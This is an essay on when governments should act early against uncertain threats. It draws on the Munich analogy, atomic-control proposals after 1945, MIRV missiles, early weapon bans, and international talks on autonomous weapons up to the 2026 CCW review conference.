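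In the model, a leader who accepts that a rival is another Hitler has already taken p to be close to one and L to be a world war, and believes that the chance to act is slipping away. Almost any early action then looks worthwhile, even though nobody has yet examined the rival. Record mainly objects that the comparison makes all aggressors look insatiable, when most states that want territory want a limited amount. He still thinks the wars over Kuwait in 1991 and against the Taliban in 2001 were justified on their own merits.

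The analogy also rests on an unrepresentative case. People remember 1936 because waiting ended in catastrophe, and forget the times when waiting or giving way turned out well. Between 1896 and 1903 Britain conceded a series of disputes to the United States, over Venezuela's border, a canal through Central America and the boundary of Alaska. Record cites this as successful appeasement, because in return Britain gained a friend that later fought on its side in two world wars. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the US secretary of the navy, warned against sitting idly by while the Soviet Union grew stronger, and several military and academic strategists favoured preventive war. A government policy paper had predicted that the Soviets would be able to launch a decisive atomic attack within four years. Truman and Eisenhower refused to strike first, and the Cold War ended without a Soviet atomic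 attack.

The remaining case in New America's article is still unresolved. In 1994 William Perry, then secretary of defense, urged Clinton to bomb North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon, arguing that it would be more dangerous to do so in two or three years, but Clinton did not. North Korea now has nuclear weapons, so Perry was right that freedom to act was shrinking. That doesn't show that bombing was the right choice, because North Korea has not used the weapons and an attack in 1994 might have started a war on the Korean peninsula. The article also questions whether anyone had the foresight to choose well in 1936. According to the article, no major British politician, including Churchill, called at the time for backing France in a preventive war, and Churchill's later certainty owed a good deal to hindsight.

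Ferguson sees the opposite bias, in which leaders are penalised politically for acting early. His view has some support from the 1930s. Record notes that Chamberlain lacked the electorate's support for a war in 1938 but had it in 1939, after Germany occupied Prague. Ferguson thinks democracies will usually act too late, so a leader who cites Munich is trying to overcome a reluctance to act that is already too strong.

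Both claims can be true, since leaders may invoke Munich because early action is hard to sell. Record writes that presidents believed the analogy and also knew how well it moved public opinion. But the analogy only works when the threat comes from a particular leader and country. It can help a president win support for a war against a dictator, but it does very little to win support for a vaccine stockpile or an inspection agency, where the penalty Ferguson describes applies in full. If that is right, democracies tend to neglect cheap, correctable early measures, even though the model's threshold for acting is low for these, and occasionally take expensive, irreversible ones, for which the threshold is high.

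Iraq also weakens the claim that voters reliably punish a leader who acts early. The Survey Group published its findings in October 2004, when it was already clear that the main reason for the war had been false. Bush won re-election the following month. The war became a serious political liability only later, as the occupation continued and casualties rose.

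## How freedom to act was lost: the atomic bomb and multiple-warhead missiles

Kissinger's premise that freedom to act shrinks with time is easier to test on weapons than on dictators. Governments record when they test a weapon, put it into service and negotiate about it, so historians can often date the loss of an option to within a few months. Two American cases are especially well documented: the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949, and the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), a missile of the late 1960s that carries several warheads and aims each at a different target. In both cases the United States had the weapon first, and some officials wanted to limit it before the Soviet Union caught up.

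### Stimson's proposal

On 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged President Truman to approach the Soviet Union about the bomb without delay. At the Potsdam conference that summer, he had asked whether America could safely share the bomb with a police state. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), Stimson wrote that he still hoped for more liberty in Russia, but that it would come slowly and that demanding it as a condition would only cause resentment.

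Stimson proposed that the United States, after a discussion with Britain, make a direct offer to the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the other two countries did the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use one without the others' consent. France, China and the United Nations could join later. Stimson put most emphasis on keeping the first talks small, because he did not think Moscow would take a proposal from a large conference seriously.

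He thought the Soviets would have their first bomb in four to twenty years, but that the date mattered much less than the state of relations with them at the time. If the Americans kept negotiating about other things with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow, and an agreement that was possible in 1945 might never be possible again. He admitted that his plan was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring the Soviet bomb forward a little, but he judged this the smaller risk. This is Kissinger's first premise, except that the Americans would be reducing their own freedom to act by carrying on as they were.

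Truman put the matter to his cabinet ten days later, on Stimson's last day in office. According to the minutes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), six of those present said they agreed with Stimson. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, led the opposition. He recalled that the country had scrapped its navy after the previous war and slept until Japan attacked. Three others wanted more time. One of them, Julius Krug, accepted Stimson's argument but asked to delay the decision for six months to allow a "cooling-off period".

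The secretary of state, James Byrnes, also wanted to wait. In October, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he told his colleagues that "we do not yet know enough" about atomic energy or the future world situation to discuss international cooperation. He wanted to see first whether the powers could work out a decent peace. Kissinger later attacked this kind of reasoning, but it was not foolish, since Soviet conduct in the peace talks would reveal something about Soviet intentions. However, Byrnes would be watching the Soviets react to an American monopoly. If Stimson was right, waiting would itself make them less cooperative, and Byrnes would then take their behaviour as evidence that cooperation had never been possible.

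### Estimates of the Soviet bomb

The time the Americans had to act depended on when the Soviet Union would get its own bomb. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collected the forecasts that officials, scientists and politicians made at the time. Most of the forecasts in the table come from his account.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
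|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Stimson | 1949 to 1965 |
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
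| 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| September 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Stimson's lower figure was almost exactly right. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had done as well in September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. They expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Forecasts did not improve over the next four years. Eleven months before the Soviet test, the CIA's most likely date for it was almost four years too late.

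Gordin gives several reasons. The United States had no agents on Soviet soil. People who said "five years" in 1945 often said it again in 1947, and few of them made clear whether they meant a reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Secret information also misled the people who had it. Groves knew that his organisation had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought Soviet industry was too damaged to build a bomb. He did not take into account that Stalin could force a ruined economy to build one anyway, and he seems not to have considered what Soviet spies had already taken from his project. The physicists who came closer were partly lucky, because the obstacles Groves listed were real and slowed the Soviet programme more than the physics did.

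Kissinger's second premise, that relevant knowledge grows as time passes, does not hold for most of this period. The Americans learned little more about the Soviet programme until it succeeded, and then they learned much more in a day. A government that waited until it could reliably date the Soviet bomb would have decided in September 1949.

### The plans for international control

Byrnes did not entirely get his way. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada committed to seeking international control of atomic energy through the United Nations, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission on the subject. To prepare an American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants, with David Lilienthal as chairman and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the main technical expert. After about seven weeks of nearly full-time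 work, the consultants set out their conclusions in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They wanted a workable plan before the arms race, which they thought had already begun, gained "such momentum that it cannot be stopped".

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report set out to make inspections provide security but ended up rejecting them as the main safeguard. Most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards atomic power, so inspectors would have to judge what a country meant to do with material it was allowed to make. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would also have to know as much as the people they were checking, because they could not look for a kind of factory they had never heard of.

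The consultants proposed instead that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own or manage the uranium mines and the dangerous plants in every country. Nations would then have no legitimate reason to run such a plant, so finding a nation running one would be a clear warning. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, which meant the Authority could control atomic energy by controlling one metal. The consultants thought the problem would have been far harder if clay or iron could also have sustained one.

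*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document became known, also considered what the United States would lose if the plan failed. Its section on the transition divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. The United States could not take back knowledge once it had shared it, but it could hand over plants and stockpiles on a schedule. If the plan collapsed halfway, the plants would still be in Tennessee and Washington State.

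Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures of knowledge might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five, but would make no appreciable difference to one that needed much longer. Disagreement about how long the monopoly would last should therefore not have stopped these disclosures. Anyone who expected it to last twenty years had almost nothing to lose by them, and anyone who expected five could lose up to a year but had little time to get an agreement. In practice, a long estimate seems to have made waiting look safe. When Byrnes argued for delay, he said he agreed most closely with Groves, who gave some of the longest estimates.

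Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept most of the consultants' plan, but in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, he added a call for swift punishment of violators that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the system of control was working.

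Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and then consider how to enforce the ban, and the veto would stay. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. The commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

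Each government wanted the other to go first in giving up something it could not easily get back. If the Americans destroyed their bombs and the Soviets cheated, the United States would have lost its counterweight to the Soviet troops in Europe while its own forces were going home. If the Soviets opened their mines and laboratories and the Americans then found a reason to keep their bombs, Moscow would have revealed its programme and gained nothing. Better information about the other side would have helped, but both had reason to be cautious even if they had read each other's intentions correctly.

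### Whether control was ever possible

Historians who think there was a real chance look mainly to the autumn of 1945. In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) writes that Truman had agreed with Stimson that "we must take Russia into our confidence", although Truman's position later proved not to be firm. Acheson, who carried Stimson's idea forward, was frightened by the bomb from the start. Alex Wellerstein's 2025 book on Truman supports part of this account. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein finds that Truman detested the weapon and did not think an arms race was inevitable. Ross counts the appointment of Baruch among Truman's missteps.

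The evidence from Moscow is much less encouraging than this evidence from Washington. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum. David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, examines the telegrams that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, exchanged during the negotiations. In November 1946 Molotov suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving it out, and Stalin approved. A Soviet scientific adviser had made a similar complaint a month before. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, which required a reasonable-looking alternative but not an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb,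 and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko reach a similar conclusion in their history of the bomb and the Cold War. According to Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they suggest that the obstacles to agreement would have remained insurmountable because governments had to choose between sovereignty and something close to international government.

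The sceptics make the stronger case about the Baruch Plan. Stalin would have had to let foreigners run his mines and reactors while the United States still had the only bombs, and the telegrams contain no sign that he considered it. Stimson's proposal is harder to judge because nobody tried it. He had asked for a private offer from one government to another and warned against open debate among many nations, but the United States then took the matter to a twelve-nation commission. A private offer might at least have produced a promise to limit the number of bombs or exchange information, though it would still have reached Moscow after Stalin had made up his mind.

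If so, the best opportunity had passed before most of the cabinet knew about the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to talk to Stalin before anyone used it. Both men refused, at a time when they did not know whether the bomb would work. The first premise holds in this case, and the freedom to act shrank faster than Stimson realised.

### Missiles with several warheads

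A MIRV missile releases its warheads one after another on separate courses. The United States began its programme partly in response to the anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) that the Soviet Union had started to deploy around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads. An attacker could overwhelm such a defence by sending more warheads than it had interceptors. Hardt adds that the programme also had a domestic cause, because the Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending and putting more warheads on each missile was much cheaper than building more missiles. He thinks President Johnson approved both MIRVs and an American ABM system more because of domestic pressures than strategic planning, without facing the instability each might cause.

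Simple arithmetic shows the instability. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker would have to fire all 1,000 to destroy 500, and would then face the other 500 with nothing left. If every missile carries three, the attacker can cover all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Both sides then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, if only from fear that the other will. (The early warheads were not accurate enough for this, and missiles on submarines would have survived, so the example shows where the technology was leading and not what either side could do in 1970.)

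The United States first flew its two MIRV missiles, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon, on 16 August 1968. In an essay that mentions the Soviet occupation of Czechoslovakia, Kissinger listed the implications of MIRVs among the matters for a new administration to review. The occupation began on 20 August, so MIRVs were already in flight testing when he recommended the review. He also warned that the government could not judge the progress of negotiations unless it could say what it meant in practice by "superiority" or "stability".

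Tests of multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) continued after Kissinger entered the White House in January 1969. That year Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, led a Senate campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing them. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the president to propose that both countries suspend further deployment of strategic weapons, but the administration did not suspend the MIRV programme.

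That same month the two governments exchanged proposals at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Vienna. The Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, though not their production, and insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow had long refused. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. Each proposal suited the side that made it. The Americans had nearly finished their tests, and a ban on testing would have stopped the Soviets from catching up. The Soviets had yet to test a MIRV, and their proposal would have let them do so while preventing the Americans from deploying theirs.

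The first Minuteman IIIs, with three warheads each, went into service in June 1970, and Poseidon followed in 1971. The SALT I agreements of May 1972 restricted ABMs to two sites on each side and froze the number of missile launchers for five years, but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The Soviet Union began flight-testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in the mid-1970s. Many of its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. By the late 1970s, American planners worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos.

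Hardt considers SALT a success taken by itself, because it limited the weapons the Soviets were building and left the Americans free to build the ones they were likely to build. For MIRVs, that advantage lasted only a few years. A summit at Vladivostok produced the first agreed ceiling on missiles with MIRVs, 1,320 for each side. Shortly afterward, in December 1974, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

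### A failure of knowledge or of will

Kissinger's regret suggests a failure of thought and does not fit the problem of conjecture very well, because the main strategic objection to MIRVs did not depend on a guess about Soviet intentions. Anyone could work it out on paper, and critics in the Senate and among scientists did so in public. The administration had time, experts and a warning written by Kissinger, its own national security adviser. It had also studied the subject. Hardt describes how Kissinger used a delay in the start of SALT in 1969 to commission a government-wide analysis of the strategic weapons that the talks might cover.

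In 1969 the Pentagon and the CIA disagreed over whether the SS-9, a Soviet missile with three warheads, could aim them separately. If it could, the Soviets were already close to having a MIRV, and an American pause would have been riskier. Nobody knew whether Moscow would accept a test ban either, and it might well have refused one that left the Americans ahead.

These doubts were reasons to make an offer that Moscow might accept and see how it replied, but they do not explain why the Americans attached a demand for inspections that the Soviets were almost certain to reject. Kissinger's memoirs explain this better. In a passage that Hardt quotes, he admitted that on arms control he had been "swayed by bureaucratic and political considerations" more than in any other set of decisions he made in office. He added that a security adviser ought to give the president his own best judgement and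 leave those considerations to the president.

The administration had some grounds for keeping MIRVs. The Soviet Union had reached parity in the number of strategic missiles and was still building, while Congress was reluctant to pay for new American ones. MIRVs were among the few programmes the United States could afford, and giving them up would have left it with less to trade at the talks. This argument weakened in 1972, when the ABM Treaty restricted Soviet missile defences to a very low level. The United States had justified MIRVs largely as a way to get through those defences, so the programme lost much of its original purpose, but it continued.

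The failure to halt MIRVs was mostly one of will. In the 1950s Kissinger had complained that officials waited for facts until they could no longer act. On MIRVs he had most of the important facts while the tests were still under way, and he was in a better position than almost anyone to press for a halt. His argument is mainly about leaders who know too little, so it is of little use when a leader knows enough but finds the decision inconvenient. A government that recognises this problem in itself would do better to set a decision date before the tests end than to commission another study.

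### What closed the options

In both cases a successful test changed what other countries knew or had to assume. Before August 1945, as Gordin notes, people could still ask whether an atomic bomb was possible, and after Hiroshima everyone knew that it was. MIRV tests mattered because they were the only part of the programme that an outsider could easily see. Radar could track several warheads as they came down in different places, but no satellite could count the warheads inside a missile in its silo. The two governments could therefore have verified a test ban without inspectors, but only until one of them had tested enough to trust the weapon. After that the other had to assume that any missile of the same type might carry several warheads.

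This mechanism applies to software at least as strongly. When a laboratory demonstrates a new capability, its rivals learn that the goal is reachable, and sometimes roughly how to reach it. After a successful missile test, the military still had to build hundreds of missiles, whereas a developer can copy a finished program in minutes. If the developer publishes it, nobody can recall every copy.

Verification is also likely to be harder for software, and here MIRVs are a closer parallel than the bomb. A Minuteman silo looked the same from above whether its missile had one warhead or three. A drone may look the same whether or not its software waits for a human order to fire, and its owner can change the software after inspectors leave. The consultants of 1946 dealt with their own inspection problem by controlling uranium. A comparable approach to AI would have to control something physical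 that the software needs, such as advanced chips or the data centres that house them. But a control that relies on scarcity may give a government less time than it expects, because most people in 1945 thought uranium was rare, and postwar searches showed that it was fairly plentiful.

Bureaucratic and industrial commitment depends only partly on physical deployment. By 1970 the armed services had MIRVs in their plans, contractors were producing them, and the missiles were going into existing silos. Silos and submarines are expensive to replace, which makes the choice of weapon hard to revise. Software is much easier to reverse, and its owner can in principle remove it overnight. But budgets, careers and training can tie a government to software almost as firmly as to a missile, particularly once it has dismissed the people who used to do the work. The United States finished taking the extra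 warheads off its Minuteman missiles in 2014, 44 years after the first of those warheads entered service, but it kept the knowledge needed to put them back.

Bargaining motives can affect decisions about any technology. Byrnes wanted to negotiate the peace before discussing the bomb, and the Nixon administration valued MIRVs partly as a bargaining chip. A government that keeps a weapon for this purpose has to keep developing it, or it loses its value in negotiations. Meanwhile the weapon gains supporters at home, and the rival starts developing its own. The United States and China would face a similar temptation in any talks on AI.

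Delay was the one protection that did depend on physical things. Stalin needed four years to match the American bomb, even with the help of spies, because his engineers had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. The Soviets began testing MIRVs about five years after the Americans. Both governments had time to negotiate during those intervals but used it poorly. A rival that steals a finished AI system faces no such delay if it has the computers to run it. A rival that has to train its own is still delayed by the time it takes to assemble chips, electricity and skilled people.

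## Rules made before a weapon is used, from exploding bullets to autonomous weapons

The United States already had the atomic bomb and was testing MIRVs when it discussed limiting these weapons. Governments have occasionally acted earlier and made rules for a weapon that no army had yet used much in battle. They did so for exploding bullets in 1868, bombs dropped from balloons in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995. They knew little about how these weapons would work in war, so they acted early in Kissinger's sense, although they were guessing about a technology more than about an enemy's plans. The balloon rule lasted less than ten years, but the other two have mostly held.

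Anyone who proposes a rule before a weapon is used has no victims to point to. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan opposed a ban on gas shells because none had been developed yet, so nobody could prove that they were cruel. An early rule can also fail to achieve its purpose, since weapons often develop in unexpected ways. In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz treats acting "too early or too late" as a general problem for international cooperation on technology.

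### Exploding bullets, 1868

In the 1860s Russia had a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, which let soldiers blow up ammunition wagons from a distance. By 1867 a newer version also exploded when it hit softer targets, including people, and caused terrible wounds. The Russian government was willing to give up the bullet if others did the same, and in 1868 it called a conference in St Petersburg. Its motives were probably mixed. Russia had suffered about 256,000 casualties in the Crimean War, and it may also have wanted to stop other armies from adopting the bullet.

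The St Petersburg Declaration bans explosive or inflammable projectiles that weigh less than 400 grams. The weight limit separates bullets from artillery shells, which every army used and none would have given up. Nineteen states signed. Britain, which relied on better weapons to make up for a small army, secured a clause that limited the ban to wars between the signatories. The clause left Britain free to use the bullets in its colonies.

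Thirty years later, Britain's new rifles made small wounds that seldom killed at once, so the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, produced a bullet that expanded inside the body. The British government argued that the declaration did not cover this "dum-dum" bullet because it did not explode. Critics in Parliament answered that it broke the spirit of the agreement. They had a good case, because the preamble condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", whether or not they exploded. The Hague conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets over British objections, with support from governments that were pleased to deprive Britain of them. Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

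The states that set the 400-gram limit did not foresee the next bullet, but the principle in the preamble gave later negotiators a way to deal with it. Those states had also agreed to revisit the subject as science improved their troops' weapons. The ban did narrow where exploding bullets proved useful. In the First World War, airmen fired explosive and incendiary bullets at airships and observation balloons, and lawyers now generally read the rule as a ban on using exploding bullets against people.

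### Balloons, 1899

States at the Hague conference of 1899 also agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons drifted with the wind, so their crews could not be sure of hitting a fort rather than the town beside it. William Crozier, an American delegate, proposed the time limit. He argued that a steerable airship might one day bomb accurately enough to shorten wars and save lives, and that states should not give up such a weapon before they had seen it.

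This looks like a sensible way to act on little knowledge. The delegates took a mild measure early and set it to lapse around when they expected to know more. But they then learned that aircraft might be useful. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had all made progress in aeronautics, and they opposed a further ban. The American lawyer Arthur Kuhn, writing in 1910, attributed their opposition mainly to the lead each had gained. He thought states had accepted the first ban because nobody had yet made much progress with aircraft as weapons.

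Britain refused to ratify the 1899 ban on dropping bombs from balloons. At the time, one of its field marshals, Lord Wolseley, was recommending that the army try it. But by 1907 Britain feared that air power would threaten its supremacy at sea, and it supported extending the ban. An Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, during the war with Turkey. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

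Because the ban had an expiry date, states could easily drop it if it proved a mistake, but they could not easily keep it. To extend it after five years, they had to agree again, and by then some of them wanted the weapon. If the ban had stayed in force until states agreed to end it, France, Germany and Italy would have had to leave it openly. They might well have done so, but it would have been harder than declining to renew.

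Some scholars of the laws of war think even this failure had some value. The 1907 conference extended the ban on bombarding undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", a phrase meant to include attacks from the air. A commission of jurists drafted fuller rules in 1923. No government adopted them, but the League of Nations invoked them in the 1930s when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. In 1977 governments finally agreed on rules for attacking targets on land from the air, in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. On this view, later rules can build on a failed one, so ten years is too soon to judge it.

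That is a plausible account of how law develops, but it is hard to test, because nobody can tell whether governments would have written the 1977 rules without the earlier attempts. It is also little help to a government that wants to prevent harm from a particular weapon, since the protocol came 78 years after the balloon ban, and the bombing campaigns of the Second World War took place in between.

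### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and aim weapons, and researchers realised that lasers might also blind soldiers permanently. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a conference of the Red Cross movement, and they worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. They made little progress for several years because most governments did not know about the research and thought such weapons were science fiction.

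The campaigners lacked victims to point to, so they used comparisons. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet that linked lasers to the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Other supporters pointed out that many countries still had the death penalty but none blinded people as a punishment. Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people, and officials who had thought such weapons were decades away began to take the matter seriously. After lobbying by Human Rights Watch and others, the US Defense Department reversed its position, cancelled its research programme and supported negotiations.

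That October the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, added a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol does not cover lasers that blind someone by accident while serving another purpose, an exception that the United States wanted. Armies therefore kept their laser range-finders, and few of them thought they needed the weapons that the protocol banned.

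Blinding lasers are a counterexample to Kissinger's third premise, because governments knew enough while they could still act easily. They could learn about the danger without waiting for a war, since doctors could describe the injury and a sales brochure was enough to show that the weapon was real. No army had yet built its plans around the laser, so the United States could cancel its programme with little disruption.

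| Rule | State of the weapon | Military demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Available, little used in war | Some, especially in Britain | Mostly held, and helped to produce the ban on expanding bullets |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Crude and inaccurate | Low at first, high by 1907 | Lapsed before the first bombing from an aeroplane |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Two models on the market | Low | Held |

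M. W. Royse, who wrote about air bombardment in the 1920s, thought that law restricts a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". The three rules broadly fit this, but a weapon's usefulness can also win support for a ban. Several governments wanted to prohibit expanding bullets because they were useful to Britain, and Britain later wanted to prohibit bombing because it might be useful to other countries. A rule's success depends on whether a state powerful enough to wreck it expects to gain from the weapon. States often can't tell whether they will gain from a weapon before anyone has used it, which makes agreement easier. Kissinger treated ignorance as a handicap that a statesman has to overcome while still free to act, but in negotiations over weapons it can be part of the reason states are free to act.

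### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

An early rule on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets once activated, was a policy that one government set for its own forces. The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, when few such weapons existed outside air and missile defence.

The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast or too heavy for a crew to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The department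 revised the directive in January 2023, adding its ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise the reviewers. The definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to "an operator" instead of "a human operator".

This was a modest measure that was easy to correct, which suited a government that knew little in 2012. It also produced knowledge, because a developer has to test a weapon realistically before asking for approval. The word "appropriate" has survived every change in the technology because it lets reviewers decide how much human control is needed. But the policy gives a rival very little assurance, because a later administration can rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally. A rival that expects the United States to build autonomous weapons has much the same reason to build them as before.

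### Twelve years of talks

International talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the CCW, the convention that had produced the laser ban. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, and in 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. The early conditions were in some ways like those before the laser ban. In 2014, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, "killer robots" seemed closer to science fiction than to military reality. Some states pledged not to pursue more autonomous systems, and many were unsure that AI would be of much use to their armed forces.

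The delegates spent much of their time on definitions. Since about 1980, navies had relied on guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. These guns arguably select their own targets, so a broad definition would have included them. In 2018 China proposed a very narrow definition, which covered a weapon only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started and it could learn by itself to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would have constrained almost nobody. More knowledge could not settle this dispute, because each government could prefer the definition that excluded the weapons it had or wanted.

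In 2023 the member states gave the experts until the review conference of November 2026 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). This wording let the experts discuss what a treaty might contain without committing any state to one.

By December 2025 the experts had a provisional description of the weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. No part of the text would be final until the experts had agreed on all of it. The description is close to the one the Pentagon had published thirteen years earlier, which suggests that a lack of workable definitions was never the main obstacle.

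The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. They reached consensus partly by deleting text. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that before the last session, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of cutting paragraphs and said that the talks needed to produce something with a real-world effect.

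### The November 2026 conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states in favor of negotiations. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That count may slightly overstate support, because JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

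Russia argued that the existing laws of war govern autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia's argument is partly right, because an attack that does not distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal whatever the weapon, and no new treaty is needed to ban it. The majority replied that states had not designed those laws for machines that make targeting decisions. The laws assume that a commander judges each attack, and they don't specify how much of that judgement a commander may leave to software.

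The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a majority was not enough. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week most states backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the essential words were in square brackets, meaning that states had not agreed on them. On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what one was. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified whether it would be binding. Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing it to accept any negotiations. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

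The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to work out an instrument, JURIST reports, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Thöni has a point, since the group's task has moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one. But the same two governments can refuse again in 2028. States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after talks in the CCW failed to produce a ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting treaty. In 2025, several European members near Russia announced that they would leave because they now thought they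 might need mines. A treaty without the main producers can still stigmatise a weapon, but its members may abandon it when they feel threatened.

### What governments learned from the wars

While the diplomats discussed definitions, armies began using AI. Boyd's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War* (2025) says the Ukrainian and Russian armies use it to help find and identify targets, pilot drones and support tactical decisions. One reason is that both sides jam radio signals at the front. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that an autonomous weapon can in theory operate without a constant link to an operator.

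Many of these drones are close to the line the experts tried to draw. A pilot may choose a target on a screen and let the software steer the drone for the last few hundred metres, after the signal is lost. Because a person has selected the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It would become one if a software update let it look for another target after losing the first.

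The Israeli army used AI to help choose targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check each target themselves. AI targeting aids were used again in the 2026 Iran war.

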